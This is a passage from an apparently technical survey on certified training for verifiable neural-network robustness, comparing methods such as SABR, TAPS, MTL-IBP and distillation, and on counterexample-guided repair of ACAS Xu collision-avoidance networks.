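Interval training makes a network easier to verify than adversarial training does, but less accurate. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained the same seven-layer network both ways on CIFAR-10, at ε = 2/255. After adversarial training with PGD, it classified 88.7% of the clean test images correctly, and 72.4% under strong attacks, but a verifier with 1,000 seconds per image could not prove robustness for any of the first ten. After interval training, the verifier proved robustness for 56.0% of the images, but clean accuracy was only 67.5%.

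The true worst-case loss lies between the attack's estimate and the interval bound, so researchers have built training losses that also lie between them. The early ones helped only at small radii. COLT, from 2020, certified 60.5% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255, compared with 52.9% for the best interval training published by 2021. At 8/255, COLT certified 27.5%, while interval training certified 35.0%. Later methods perform well at both radii.

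### Intervals on a small box around the attack

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, proposed SABR, short for small adversarial bounding regions. It computes intervals for only a small part of the allowed region, and an attack decides which part. For each training image, SABR has four steps:

1. Run PGD over the whole region, which has radius ε, and keep the worst input found.
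2. Set the radius of a smaller box to λε, where λ is a fixed ratio between 0 and 1.
3. Centre the small box on the worst input. If the box sticks out of the region, move its centre inwards until it fits.
4. Pass the small box through the network with interval bounds and compute the loss from the resulting score differences.

With λ = 1 this is interval training, and as λ shrinks to zero it becomes adversarial training.

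The two-neuron network from the first section, h(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, shows the effect. Its smallest margin is 0.5, but the interval bound over the whole region is −0.5. Suppose λ = 0.1 and PGD ends at x = 1. The centre of the small box moves in to 0.9, so the box runs from 0.8 to 1. On that box ReLU(x) is at most 1 and ReLU(−x) is zero, so the interval bound is 0.5, the true minimum. The estimate stays at 0.5 for λ up to 0.5. For larger λ, the box extends below zero and the estimate is 1.5 − 2λ, which falls to −0.5 at λ = 1.

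In a large network, shrinking the box reduces its final width more than proportionally, so a box with a twentieth of the radius comes out less than a twentieth as wide. Müller and colleagues found that most linear layers widen a box by a factor of between 10 and 100. ReLU layers counteract some of this because inactive neurons contribute no width, but a wide box pushes some of those neurons across zero. Trained networks have more inactive neurons than active ones, and Müller and colleagues proved that under this kind of imbalance, the average width after a ReLU layer grows faster than in proportion to the width before it.

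SABR training produced far fewer unstable neurons, which slow a verifier down, than PGD training did, and it kept more neurons active than interval training did. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, judged by intervals over the whole region, 65.5% of neurons were unstable after PGD training, 3.7% after SABR and 1.2% after interval training. On individual images, 35.9% of neurons were active in the SABR network, compared with 36.5% in the PGD-trained network and 26.2% in the interval-trained one.

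SABR's loss also conflicts less with ordinary accuracy than interval training's loss does. Müller and colleagues compared the direction in which each loss moves the weights with that of the ordinary loss on clean images. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.56 for interval training and 0.81 for SABR with λ = 0.05.

In the original tests at ε = 2/255, SABR reached 79.2% clean and 62.8% certified accuracy, compared with 66.8% and 52.9% for interval training. At ε = 8/255, SABR raised clean accuracy from 48.9% to 52.4% but certified accuracy only from 35.0% to 35.1%.

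These results depend on the verifier used after training. When Müller and colleagues trained with λ = 1, plain intervals, linear relaxation and branch and bound gave similar results. As they reduced λ, the share of images that intervals could certify fell quickly. The share that branch and bound could certify rose at first, because the networks were becoming more accurate, and fell only when λ became too small. A developer with only an interval verifier would see no benefit from SABR.

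### Intervals for the first layers, an attack for the rest

SABR combines the attack and the bound in the input region. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAPS, which splits the network into two parts and uses the bound on the first and the attack on the second. Propagating intervals for the whole input region through the first part gives a box of possible intermediate values. PGD then searches that box for the values that maximize the loss. The box includes combinations of values that no image produces, which can make the loss too high. This partly cancels with the error from PGD, which may miss the worst point and make the loss too low. Using intervals only in the first part also keeps their error from multiplying through the later layers.

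TAPS runs a separate attack for each rival class. A single attack on the overall loss can end at a point that the network classifies correctly, even when attacks aimed at particular classes would find misclassified points in the same box.

To train the first layers, the backward pass must compute how the loss changes as the edges of the box move, but the point that an attack returns has no well-defined derivative with respect to those edges. Mao and colleagues supply an artificial one, which they call a gradient connector. For each coordinate, an edge receives the full gradient if the attacked point lies on it. The share falls steadily as the point moves away and reaches zero at the middle of the interval. A simpler rule that passed the gradient on only when the point lay exactly on an edge would leave many coordinates with no gradient, and a tiny movement of the box could switch the gradient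 on or off.

TAPS gives no improvement on the two-neuron example. If the cut comes after the hidden layer, the interval bounds allow each ReLU term to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the attack sets both to 1, and the estimate is −0.5 again. All the looseness in that network comes from ignoring the fact that the two neurons share an input, which happens before the attack begins. TAPS can help more in deeper networks. Mao and colleagues measured how far each training loss was from the true worst-case loss on a small convolutional network. SABR's average error was a sixth of the interval loss's, and TAPS's was a fifth of SABR's.

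A loss close to the true worst case does not train the network to be easy to verify. Mao and colleagues therefore multiplied the TAPS loss by the ordinary interval loss, so that training also tightens the bounds. They also tested a version called STAPS, which starts from SABR's small box rather than the whole input region.

### Mixing the two losses directly

In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) proposed that a good loss for combining attacks and bounds mainly needs a single setting, α, that moves it continuously from one to the other. The loss should equal the loss at the attacked input when α = 0, rise steadily as α increases, and equal the loss computed from the bounds when α = 1. They call such a loss expressive. SABR's loss qualifies, with λ serving as α.

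The simplest way to build such a loss is to take a weighted average. MTL-IBP averages the two losses:

L = α · (loss from the interval bounds) + (1 − α) · (loss at the attacked input).

CC-IBP instead averages the score differences from the bounds with those at the attacked input, in the same proportions, and then computes one loss from the result. In most experiments, De Palma and colleagues used an attack with a single gradient step, which keeps training fast.

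For the two-neuron network, take the loss to be minus the margin, and let α = 0.1. The interval bound of −0.5 gives a loss of 0.5, and the attack's margin of 0.5 gives a loss of −0.5. MTL-IBP combines them into

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.4,

which corresponds to a margin of 0.4. This is slightly below the true minimum of 0.5, and much closer to it than the interval bound. CC-IBP gives the same answer here because this loss is a straight-line function of the margin. The usual classifier loss is curved. For two classes it is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin, and then CC-IBP gives 0.513 and MTL-IBP 0.524. De Palma and colleagues proved that, for a convex loss such as this one, CC-IBP's value is never the larger of the two at the same α.

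The weights show what α does during training. Give the neurons adjustable weights again, so that h(x) = 1.5 − p·ReLU(x) − q·ReLU(−x), and suppose that the attack ends at x = 1. The attack's margin is 1.5 − p and the interval bound is 1.5 − p − q, so the mixed margin is

1.5 − p − αq.

Adversarial training would reduce only p, and interval training would reduce p and q equally. With α = 0.1, training reduces p at the full rate and q at a tenth of that rate. When a later attack ends at −1, training reduces q at the full rate and p at a tenth of it. Training therefore reduces every weight that loosens the bound, but it most strongly reduces the weight responsible for the violation that is closest to happening.

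The best α depends on the verifier. De Palma and colleagues explain that a less precise verifier needs a larger α, because the network must be flat enough for looser bounds to succeed. They also tested the assumption behind SABR and TAPS that a closer estimate of the worst-case loss gives a better network. For SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, the settings with the closest estimates did not necessarily give the best accuracies. This would make sense if training must also keep the network easy enough to verify, besides measuring its robustness.

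### Why the training loss need not be a sound bound

None of these losses is guaranteed to be at least as large as the true worst-case loss. If PGD starts at exactly zero in the two-neuron example, it does not move and returns a margin of 1.5. With α = 0.1, MTL-IBP then gives 0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.3. SABR with λ = 0.1 covers only the box from −0.1 to 0.1 and also gives 1.3. The true smallest margin is 0.5, so both methods overestimate it by 0.8.

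Such an error cannot produce a false certificate, because the training loss is not used to certify anything. After training, the weights are fixed, and a sound verifier checks every test image over its whole region. Its proofs do not depend on how the weights were trained. An optimistic loss can only produce a worse network, which either is not robust on some images or takes too long to verify on them.

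A network trained with a small α may need a great deal of branch and bound to verify, whereas one trained purely on intervals needs very little. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying the MTL-IBP networks they had selected at ε = 2/255, and 1,585 hours on the SABR networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. With a limit of 100 seconds, the totals fell to 208 and 227 hours, and the comparison between methods came out the same. They argue that researchers should train networks that are quick to verify instead of allowing ever longer time limits to certify a few more images.

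### Comparing the methods on equal terms

Each of the papers above reported progress over earlier methods, but mostly by comparing its results with those methods' published figures. Those figures came from different verifiers, time limits and amounts of tuning. Mao, Balauca and Vechev built CTBench, a shared code library, to remove these differences. It trains every method on the same seven-layer network and verifies the results with the same tool.

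CTBench also found mistakes in existing code for batch normalisation. Some programs used one mean and spread when searching for an attack and another when computing the clean loss, so the attack targeted a slightly different network from the one being trained. After CTBench corrected this and tuned every method systematically, nearly all of them beat their published results. The older methods often gained the most, so the advantage of the newer ones shrank. By the published figures, interval training left 8.2% more handwritten digits uncertified at ε = 0.3 than the best newer method. In CTBench the difference was 2.5%.

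CTBench still reported a single result for each method. Every method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so results are hard to compare when researchers prefer different balances. Kaulen and colleagues instead compared trade-off curves, which contain the settings that no other setting beats on both accuracies. For each method and benchmark, they ran three automated searches of 100 trials each, adjusting the learning rate, schedule, attack strength, training radius and the method's own mixing parameter together. Fast, incomplete verifiers guided the searches, and α,β-CROWN then checked the networks on the resulting curve, or a representative selection where several were nearly identical.

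The table shows one point from each of their curves next to the CTBench result they matched it with. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of 64 × 64 photographs.

| Training method | Clean, CTBench | Certified, CTBench | Clean, retuned | Certified, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255** | | | | |
| Intervals | 67.5% | 56.0% | 69.2% | 56.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6% | 57.1% | 76.3% | 60.9% |
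| SABR | 77.9% | 63.6% | 80.2% | 64.4% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| **CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255** | | | | |
| Intervals | 48.5% | 35.3% | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| CROWN-IBP | 48.3% | 32.6% | 52.5% | 34.4% |
| SABR | 52.7% | 35.3% | 56.1% | 34.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 54.3% | 35.4% | 54.2% | 35.3% |
| **Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255** | | | | |
| Intervals | 26.8% | 19.8% | 32.1% | 21.6% |
| CROWN-IBP | 28.4% | 22.1% | 30.8% | 22.2% |
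| SABR | 30.6% | 21.0% | 42.1% | 27.4% |
| MTL-IBP | 36.0% | 27.7% | 39.8% | 30.7% |

Kaulen and colleagues did not retune TAPS or STAPS. In CTBench, STAPS certified 64.2%, 35.1% and 22.3% on the three benchmarks.

#### What tuning changed

Researchers had undertuned the older methods. At ε = 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained almost nine points of clean accuracy and almost four of certified accuracy over its CTBench result. On Tiny ImageNet, plain interval training gained more than five points of clean accuracy. The newer methods also had room to improve. SABR's clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet rose from 30.6% to 42.1%.

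At the smaller radii, SABR is generally the better choice for clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for certified accuracy. Another point on SABR's curve at 2/255 has 82.0% clean and 64.1% certified accuracy. Many of these differences are tiny, however. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained their networks from three random starting points, the results had a standard deviation of up to half a percentage point, and they treat smaller differences as insignificant. By that standard, the highest certified accuracies they list for the two methods on CIFAR-10 are not significantly different, but on Tiny ImageNet MTL-IBP's 30.7% is clearly higher than SABR's 28.9%.

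The methods differ much less at 8/255. All four contribute points to the combined trade-off curve, and their certified accuracies in the table lie within about one point of each other. Shi and colleagues had already reached 35.0% with plain intervals in 2021. Since then, the newer losses have mainly added a few points of clean accuracy, and tuned interval training has achieved part of that gain too.

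A better verifier would not help much at a radius of 8/255. In CTBench, MTL-IBP's network had a certified accuracy of 35.4% at that radius, and attacks failed on 36.0% of the test images, so at most 0.6% of the images were robust but unproved. At 2/255 the corresponding gap was 3.3%. Further progress at 8/255 therefore requires a more robust network. A network of this size can be at least somewhat more resistant to attacks, since the best attack-trained network in CTBench withstood them on 42.5% of the images at 8/255, with a clean accuracy of 79.0%, though nobody can certify it.

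The certified networks also tend to fail on the same images. Six training methods all failed to certify the same 452 of 10,000 handwritten digits at ε = 0.3. If the methods had failed independently, they would have had almost no failures in common. Mao and colleagues suggest that some images are intrinsically harder. Since all six methods rely on intervals, they may also share a weakness.

#### Tuning on the test images

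Research groups in this field commonly choose their settings by accuracy on the test images, which is bad practice because it favours settings that happen to suit those images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same so that their results would be comparable, then measured the effect by repeating the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing the settings. At ε = 2/255, every curve obtained this way was worse than the one tuned on the test images, and at 8/255 nearly every one was. Some of the loss might come from having fewer images to train on. Even so, they conclude that published results substantially overstate how well these networks would do on new images. The figures in the table above have the same flaw.

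### Learning from a teacher that resists attacks

An attack-trained network has learned something useful about images, even though no verifier can handle it. Two methods from 2026 try to transfer this knowledge through distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. In both, the teacher is attack-trained and has the same architecture as the student.

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained the student to imitate the teacher's features, the values that enter the final layer. The method, CC-Dist, adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss. For each feature, it mixes the student's value at the attacked input with each of the feature's interval limits over the whole region, in proportions set by α. This gives a lower and an upper value, and the penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's value on the clean image to whichever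 of the two is farther away. Training therefore pulls the student's whole range for each feature towards the teacher's value, and the range has to narrow to get close.

Melis and colleagues left the features alone and used the teacher's output probabilities. Their method, AD-CERT, has the same form as MTL-IBP:

L = α · (loss from the interval bounds) + (1 − α) · (mismatch between teacher and student).

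The mismatch compares the teacher's probabilities on the clean image with the student's probabilities on the attacked one. Melis and colleagues point out that the usual loss, which uses the correct label, keeps falling as the margin grows, while a teacher's probabilities set a finite target. For example, if the teacher gives one class 90% and another 10%, the target is a score difference of ln 9, or about 2.2. They suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother.

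Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. The figures for CC-IBP and CC-Dist are averages over six training runs.

| Benchmark | CC-IBP | CC-Dist | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 79.8%, 63.5% | 81.6%, 64.4% | 79.2%, 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 54.1%, 34.9% | 55.2%, 35.1% | 53.7%, 35.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 41.3%, 26.5% | 43.9%, 27.6% | 40.1%, 28.2% |
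| ImageNet at 64 × 64, ε = 1/255 | 26.4%, 13.6% | 28.6%, 14.1% | not tested |

On the last benchmark, certified accuracy has more than doubled since Gowal and colleagues' interval training in 2019. CC-Dist's improvement over CC-IBP is statistically significant in every row except for certified accuracy at 8/255. The students are far easier to certify than their teachers. At ε = 2/255, the verifier certified 1.2% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images for a teacher and 64.4% for its student. The student's clean accuracy on the full test set was lower, at 81.6% compared with the teacher's 88.2%.

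A student trained to imitate the teacher only on clean images was much less robust than the teacher. Melis and colleagues trained one this way without any bounds, and its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, was 30.7% at ε = 2/255, compared with 72.4% for the teacher. At 8/255 its accuracy was 0.5%, compared with 42.5%. When the student was instead trained to give attacked images the same probabilities that the teacher gave the clean versions, its accuracy was within about a point of the teacher's at 8/255 and slightly higher at 2/255.

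It is less clear which kind of distillation is better. Melis and colleagues trained both with the same code library, teacher and settings. At 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.2% and CC-Dist 59.8%, although CC-Dist had the higher clean accuracy. But they had chosen the settings for AD-CERT, and De Palma's own CC-Dist networks certify 64.4% on average. Melis and colleagues accept that more tuning might narrow the gap, and the published figures suggest that it would nearly close it.

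The same doubt applies to distillation's lead over the older losses. Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT mostly with CTBench figures and reported the best certified accuracy of any ReLU network on all their benchmarks. But on Tiny ImageNet, the retuned MTL-IBP certifies 30.7%, about two and a half points more than AD-CERT, with nearly the same clean accuracy and no teacher. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the retuned SABR is within half a point of CC-Dist on both clean and certified accuracy. Nobody has yet given the distillation methods the same 300 trials. De Palma's comparison with CC-IBP is better evidence that distillation itself helps, because it trained both methods with the same code and repeated the runs.

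SortNet, a different kind of network from 2022, has the best certified accuracy at ε = 8/255. It replaces the usual layers with ones whose outputs can never change by more than their inputs do, so a large enough margin on the clean image proves robustness. It certifies 40.4% of CIFAR-10 images at this radius, with 54.8% clean accuracy. At 2/255 it certifies only 56.9%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at the larger radius.

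### Using bounds to resist attacks alone

Most developers who want robust classifiers train them against attacks and test them with stronger ones, without asking for proofs. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) examines whether interval bounds could help these developers too.

The main opportunity is in training with one-step attacks, which is much faster than training with PGD but can suddenly fail. The network still resists the one-step attack, but its accuracy under PGD drops to about zero. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting and link it to networks that curve sharply within the allowed region, where a single gradient step is a poor guide to where the loss is highest. Interval bounds are loose on such networks. De Palma and colleagues found that the interval loss was lower on networks trained with more attack steps,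 so they tried reducing it directly.

A third mixed loss, Exp-IBP, averages the logarithms of the attack loss and the bound loss instead of the losses themselves. When tuned for resistance to attacks rather than for certified accuracy, it prevented catastrophic overfitting in the settings researchers usually test. In a few of those settings, it matched or beat five-step PGD training while using only a one-step attack. The results were relatively better on shallower networks and with longer training. When a shallower network was trained for longer, plain interval training, which uses no attack, produced networks that resisted attacks better than ten-step PGD training did at large radii on CIFAR-10.

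Computing interval bounds for every training image takes extra time, which matters when a one-step attack is used for its speed. De Palma and colleagues therefore devised ForwAbs, a penalty that replaces the interval loss and needs only one extra pass through the network. It also prevented catastrophic overfitting, with much less overhead.

Adversarial training can still defend against attacks better than certified training. In CTBench, a network trained with a stronger form of adversarial training withstood attacks on 42.5% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, compared with 36.1% for the SABR network and 35.9% for a network trained with ordinary PGD. Both adversarially trained networks also classified about 79% of clean images correctly, compared with 52.7% for SABR.

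## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks repaired with counterexamples

Networks that steer aircraft have only a few inputs and a short list of specifications. Each specification covers a large region of the input space, whereas image classifiers need proofs around thousands of separate images. Developers may start with a network that already works well and breaks a specification in only a few places. Repairing it means changing its weights so that it meets the specification and otherwise behaves as before. The usual method is to find a counterexample, retrain the network on it, and repeat until a verifier proves that none are left.

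### The networks and their properties

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers designed it as a lookup table of about two gigabytes, but that is too large for many aircraft computers, so they trained 45 small networks to approximate the table. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's bearing and heading relative to the system's own aircraft, and the speeds of both aircraft. The system chooses which network to use based on its previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

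The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (COC), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system advises whichever has the lowest score. The order of the other scores matters too. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) explains that because sensors are imperfect, the system averages the scores over all the states the aircraft might be in before it chooses.

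Katz and colleagues wrote ten safety properties for these networks when they tested Reluplex in 2017. Property 2 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower. Clear of conflict should then never be the worst option:

if distance ≥ 55,947.691, own speed ≥ 1,145 and intruder speed ≤ 60,
then score(COC) ≤ the highest of the other four scores.

Property 3 concerns an intruder that is close, straight ahead and approaching. The network must not advise clear of conflict:

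if 1,500 ≤ distance ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ bearing ≤ 0.06, heading ≥ 3.10, own speed ≥ 980 and intruder speed ≥ 960,
then score(COC) > the lowest of the other four scores.

Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians. For property 2, the margin is the highest of the other four scores minus the score for COC. Papers on repair count a margin of exactly zero as satisfying the property. Property 3 rules out one advisory but does not specify which of the other four is right, so the network still has to learn that from the table.

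Reluplex proved properties 3 and 4 on all 42 networks tested. It proved property 1 on 41 networks, which took about 110 hours in total, and ran out of time on the other four. Properties 5 to 10 each concern a single network. Reluplex proved four of them, timed out on property 7 and refuted property 8. Property 2 applies to the 36 networks whose previous advisory was anything other than "clear of conflict", and Reluplex found counterexamples on 35 of them. The ten properties are still a competition benchmark. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), tools had 116 seconds for each question.

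Leino and colleagues report that 36 of the 45 networks violate at least one property. Other counts differ slightly, mostly because of property 2. Later work found that 34 networks violate this property, rather than 35. One group tested it on all 45 networks, including the nine it was not written for, and found that 43 violated it.

Some of these violations are more serious than others. Katz and colleagues report that the violations of property 2 were later judged acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so they may still advise a turn when the intruder is far away. Property 8 requires the network to advise either clear of conflict or weak left when vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left. Its counterexample revealed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had also shown this disagreement,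 and the developers planned to fix it by retraining. Most of the repair experiments nevertheless concern property 2, because it provides dozens of faulty networks to repair.

### How the repair loop works

Repair can be written as an optimisation problem:

minimise J(w) over the weights w, subject to h(w, x) ≥ 0 for every x in C.

Here h is the margin, C is the region, and J measures how badly the network does its ordinary task, usually with the original training loss. The difficulty is that C contains infinitely many inputs, and each one adds a constraint. The repair loop works with a finite list instead:

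1. Search C for an input with a negative margin, with a fast falsifier first and with a verifier if the falsifier finds nothing.
2. If the verifier proves that there is no such input, stop.
3. Otherwise, add the counterexample to the list.
4. Retrain the network to keep J small while giving every input on the list a margin of at least zero.
5. Return to step 1.

Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, carry out step 4 with a penalty. For counterexamples x₁, x₂ and so on, they train the network on the loss

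J(w) + μ₁ · max(0, −h(w, x₁)) + μ₂ · max(0, −h(w, x₂)) + …

Each penalty is zero once its counterexample has been removed. The penalty weights μ start at 1. After a round of training, SpecRepair doubles the weight of every counterexample that remains and trains again.

A faulty version of the two-neuron network shows the effect. Let h(x) = 1.5 − p·ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, with p = 2.5. The margin at x = 1 is −1. Suppose only p can change, and J = (p − 2.5)², which increases as p moves away from its original value. With μ = 1, the loss is smallest at p = 2, where the margin at x = 1 is still −0.5. Doubling μ to 2 moves the minimum to p = 1.5, where the margin is zero and the network is repaired. Doubling μ again would not move the minimum, because the penalty is already zero at p = 1.5 and reducing p further would only increase J. The method therefore changes the network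 no more than the counterexample requires.

The choice of counterexample affects how many rounds the loop needs. If the search had returned x = 0.8 instead, where the margin is −0.5, retraining would have stopped at p = 1.875. The margin at x = 1 would still have been −0.375, so the loop would have needed another round.

### Repairing property 2

SpecRepair searches for counterexamples with a global optimiser, which spreads sample points over the region and refines the promising ones. When the search finds nothing, the verifier ERAN checks the network. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested the tool on 36 repair problems with a limit of three hours each. Thirty-three concerned property 2 on different networks. The other three concerned property 7, property 8, and a combination of five properties on one network. The original training data is not public, so they used random inputs labelled by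 the original network for retraining and for measuring accuracy. Accuracy is therefore the share of inputs on which the repaired network gives the same advice as the original.

SpecRepair was compared with three other tools. nRepair sends violating inputs to a copy of the network with modified weights. DL2 trains on a loss compiled from the specification but has no verifier to confirm the result. Minimal modification uses a verifier to compute new weights directly.

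| Tool | Repaired, out of 36 | Median accuracy | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 5 to 10 minutes |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 10 seconds |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 3 hours |
| Minimal modification | 0 | – | timed out |

nRepair was fast and fixed one more network than SpecRepair, but it changed the advice on about one input in eight. The paper gives two medians for SpecRepair's running time, 300 and 573 seconds. SpecRepair spent most of its time on verification, which took a median of 265 seconds in the breakdown for the 300-second figure, compared with 13 seconds for retraining and 6.5 seconds for the counterexample search.

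The only successful repairs were of property 2. No tool repaired property 7, property 8 or the combination of five, so the one violation that the developers of ACAS Xu had treated as a real fault remained.

In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) repeated the repair experiment on all 34 networks they found to violate property 2. They kept SpecRepair's retraining method but tried three sources of counterexamples. The first was an optimal verifier, which finds the input with the lowest margin in the whole region. The second was an early-exit verifier, which stops at the first violation it finds. The third used SpecRepair's global search (SpecAttack) until it found no more counterexamples, then switched to the early-exit verifier.

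| Source of counterexamples | Repaired, out of 34 | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal verifier | 28 | 99.6% |
| Early-exit verifier | 34 | 99.5% |
| SpecAttack, then early-exit verifier | 34 | 99.6% |

The optimal verifier's six failures were all timeouts. Boetius and colleagues attribute the higher success rate since 2021 to improvements in how the program works with its verifier.

One repair was much worse than the medians suggest. After repair with the SpecAttack version, the network N₂,₇ agreed with the original on only 14.5% of inputs. SpecRepair's 2021 repair of this network had the same agreement, but the repair that used the early-exit verifier alone agreed on 99.5%. The average change in the scores was almost identical in the two 2023 repairs, at 0.16 and 0.17. This suggests that the network's best scores are nearly tied over much of its input range, so a small shift in the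 wrong direction changes the advice for most inputs. Both repaired networks were proved to satisfy property 2, but that property concerns only whether clear of conflict is the worst option. Developers therefore have to test a repaired network on its ordinary task as well as verify it.

The loop is less suited to local robustness because each image adds its own region to the specification. Boetius and colleagues repaired a digit classifier for only 25 training images at a time. They chose specifications of this size so that they could run many experiments, and describe them as too small to be useful in practice. Certified training, by contrast, produces networks that a verifier can prove robust on thousands of images not used in training.

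### Gradients, sampling or a verifier

Verifiers are slow at finding counterexamples because they also do the work needed for a proof. PGD is the natural alternative. For digits, Boetius and colleagues found that PGD was about ten times faster than the early-exit verifier and sometimes found worse violations. Repair that began with PGD was fastest in 70% of their 50 cases, while the early-exit verifier alone was fastest in 26%.

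On ACAS Xu, PGD generally failed to find any counterexamples. The paper doesn't explain why, but the size of the input regions may be the reason. The region for property 2 includes every bearing and every heading, whereas a digit's region is a small neighbourhood of one image. A local search can easily start in the wrong part of such a large region, and PGD had only ten random starts. It might still find counterexamples with the much larger batches of starting points that verifiers such as α,β-CROWN use.

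SpecAttack has the opposite strengths. It also uses gradients, but only to refine points after sampling the whole region. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which is a serious obstacle for the 784 pixels of a digit but not for five inputs. On ACAS Xu it found counterexamples about ten times faster than the early-exit verifier. The speedup over a whole repair was smaller, because its counterexamples sometimes led to more rounds of retraining or to networks that took the verifier longer to check.

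It is also possible to search without gradients. Das, Mohalik and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, first reduce the property to a single score to push up or down. For property 2, the search tries to raise the score for clear of conflict. It then repeats three steps:

1. Draw 150 random points from the current box of inputs and stop if any of them violates the property.
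2. Rank the points by the chosen score.
3. Choose one good point and one input coordinate at random, and shrink the box along that coordinate to cut off the worse points.

This search found a violation in every case where an exact verifier, NNENUM, had found one, and it was usually faster. For property 2 on the network N₂,₉, it took half a second, compared with 6 seconds for the verifier Neurify and 50 for NNENUM. NNENUM was faster on property 8. The reported times somewhat overstate the search's speed, because Das and colleagues timed only the cases in which it succeeded in more than 90 of 100 runs, and left the failed runs out of the averages. When a property holds, the search runs until it reaches its time limit or its box has shrunk to almost nothing.

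A falsifier can therefore speed up a repair, but a verifier is still needed to confirm that the repaired network meets its specification. Ideally the verifier would run only once, at the end, but Boetius and colleagues often needed several more rounds of repair with counterexamples that the falsifier had missed.

It is also unclear whether worse violations are more useful for training. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues got more successful repairs when their optimiser searched for the lowest margin it could find instead of stopping at the first negative one. The optimal verifier also tended to need fewer rounds in the later experiments, but proving that a violation was the worst one usually took more time than the fewer rounds saved. The best compromise may be a falsifier that quickly finds bad violations without proving that they are the worst, as PGD did on digits.

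### Does the loop always end?

If the loop ends, the verifier has proved the specification. Boetius and colleagues proved that the final weights also solve the full repair problem, even though training used only a finite list of inputs. The last retraining minimised J under only some of the full problem's constraints, but its solution satisfies all of them, so no solution of the full problem can have a lower J. The proof assumes that every retraining step finds a minimum of J that removes all the listed counterexamples, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

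Whether the loop ends depends on the model, the region and the verifier:

| Model and region | Verifier | Does the loop end? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, bounded region with flat sides | optimal | always |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron, box | optimal | always |
| Neural network, bounded region | optimal | unknown |
| Neural network, unbounded region | optimal | not always |
| Any model | early-exit | not always |

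The proof for linear models uses the fact that a linear function over a box has its minimum at a corner. An optimal verifier can therefore always return a corner, and since there are finitely many corners, it must eventually return one that is already on the list. Retraining has made the margin there at least zero, and this is the lowest margin in the region, so the specification holds. The same argument works for a single neuron, whose output only rises or only falls as any one input increases.

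The argument also led to a better way to repair linear models. If only the corners matter, a developer can write one constraint for each corner and solve the whole problem at once, with no loop. Boetius and colleagues did this for models that look up positions in a database. At the stricter of two error limits, 72% of the models met their specification, compared with 58% for SpecRepair.

For a network with hidden layers, the point with the lowest margin can be anywhere inside the region, and it can move whenever the weights change. The list of possible counterexamples is then infinite, so the proof no longer holds.

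With an early-exit verifier, the loop can fail even on a trivial model. Suppose the margin is w − x for x between 0 and 1, and the objective J is the absolute value of w. The specification requires w to be at least 1, and training starts at w = 0. If the verifier returns x = 1/6, retraining raises w only to 1/6. The verifier may then return 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, with 1/2 − 1/(N + 2) in round N. Each of these is a valid counterexample, but w never reaches even 1/2. An optimal verifier would return x = 1 in the first round, and one retraining would complete the repair.

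Even with an optimal verifier, repair may also never finish if the input region is unbounded. Suppose that ReLU(w − x) + ReLU(−w) must be at least 1 for every real number x, and that training minimizes J = ReLU(−w). The best solution is w = −1. But J is lowest when w is zero or more, so training starts there. The verifier then returns a counterexample x that is at least as large as w, and retraining can fix it by raising w to at least x + 1. The verifier can always find a larger x, so w keeps growing, away from the solution.

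ACAS Xu falls under the unsolved case. Property 2 sets no upper limit on distance, but its input region is still bounded because each network has a bounded range of inputs. Boetius and colleagues saw no sign of endless loops with either kind of verifier in their experiments. Repairs failed because they reached the time limit or because retraining could not remove the counterexamples already found. Repair with the early-exit verifier succeeded on every ACAS Xu network, even though the theory is least favourable for that verifier.

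### Training on bounds over a divided region

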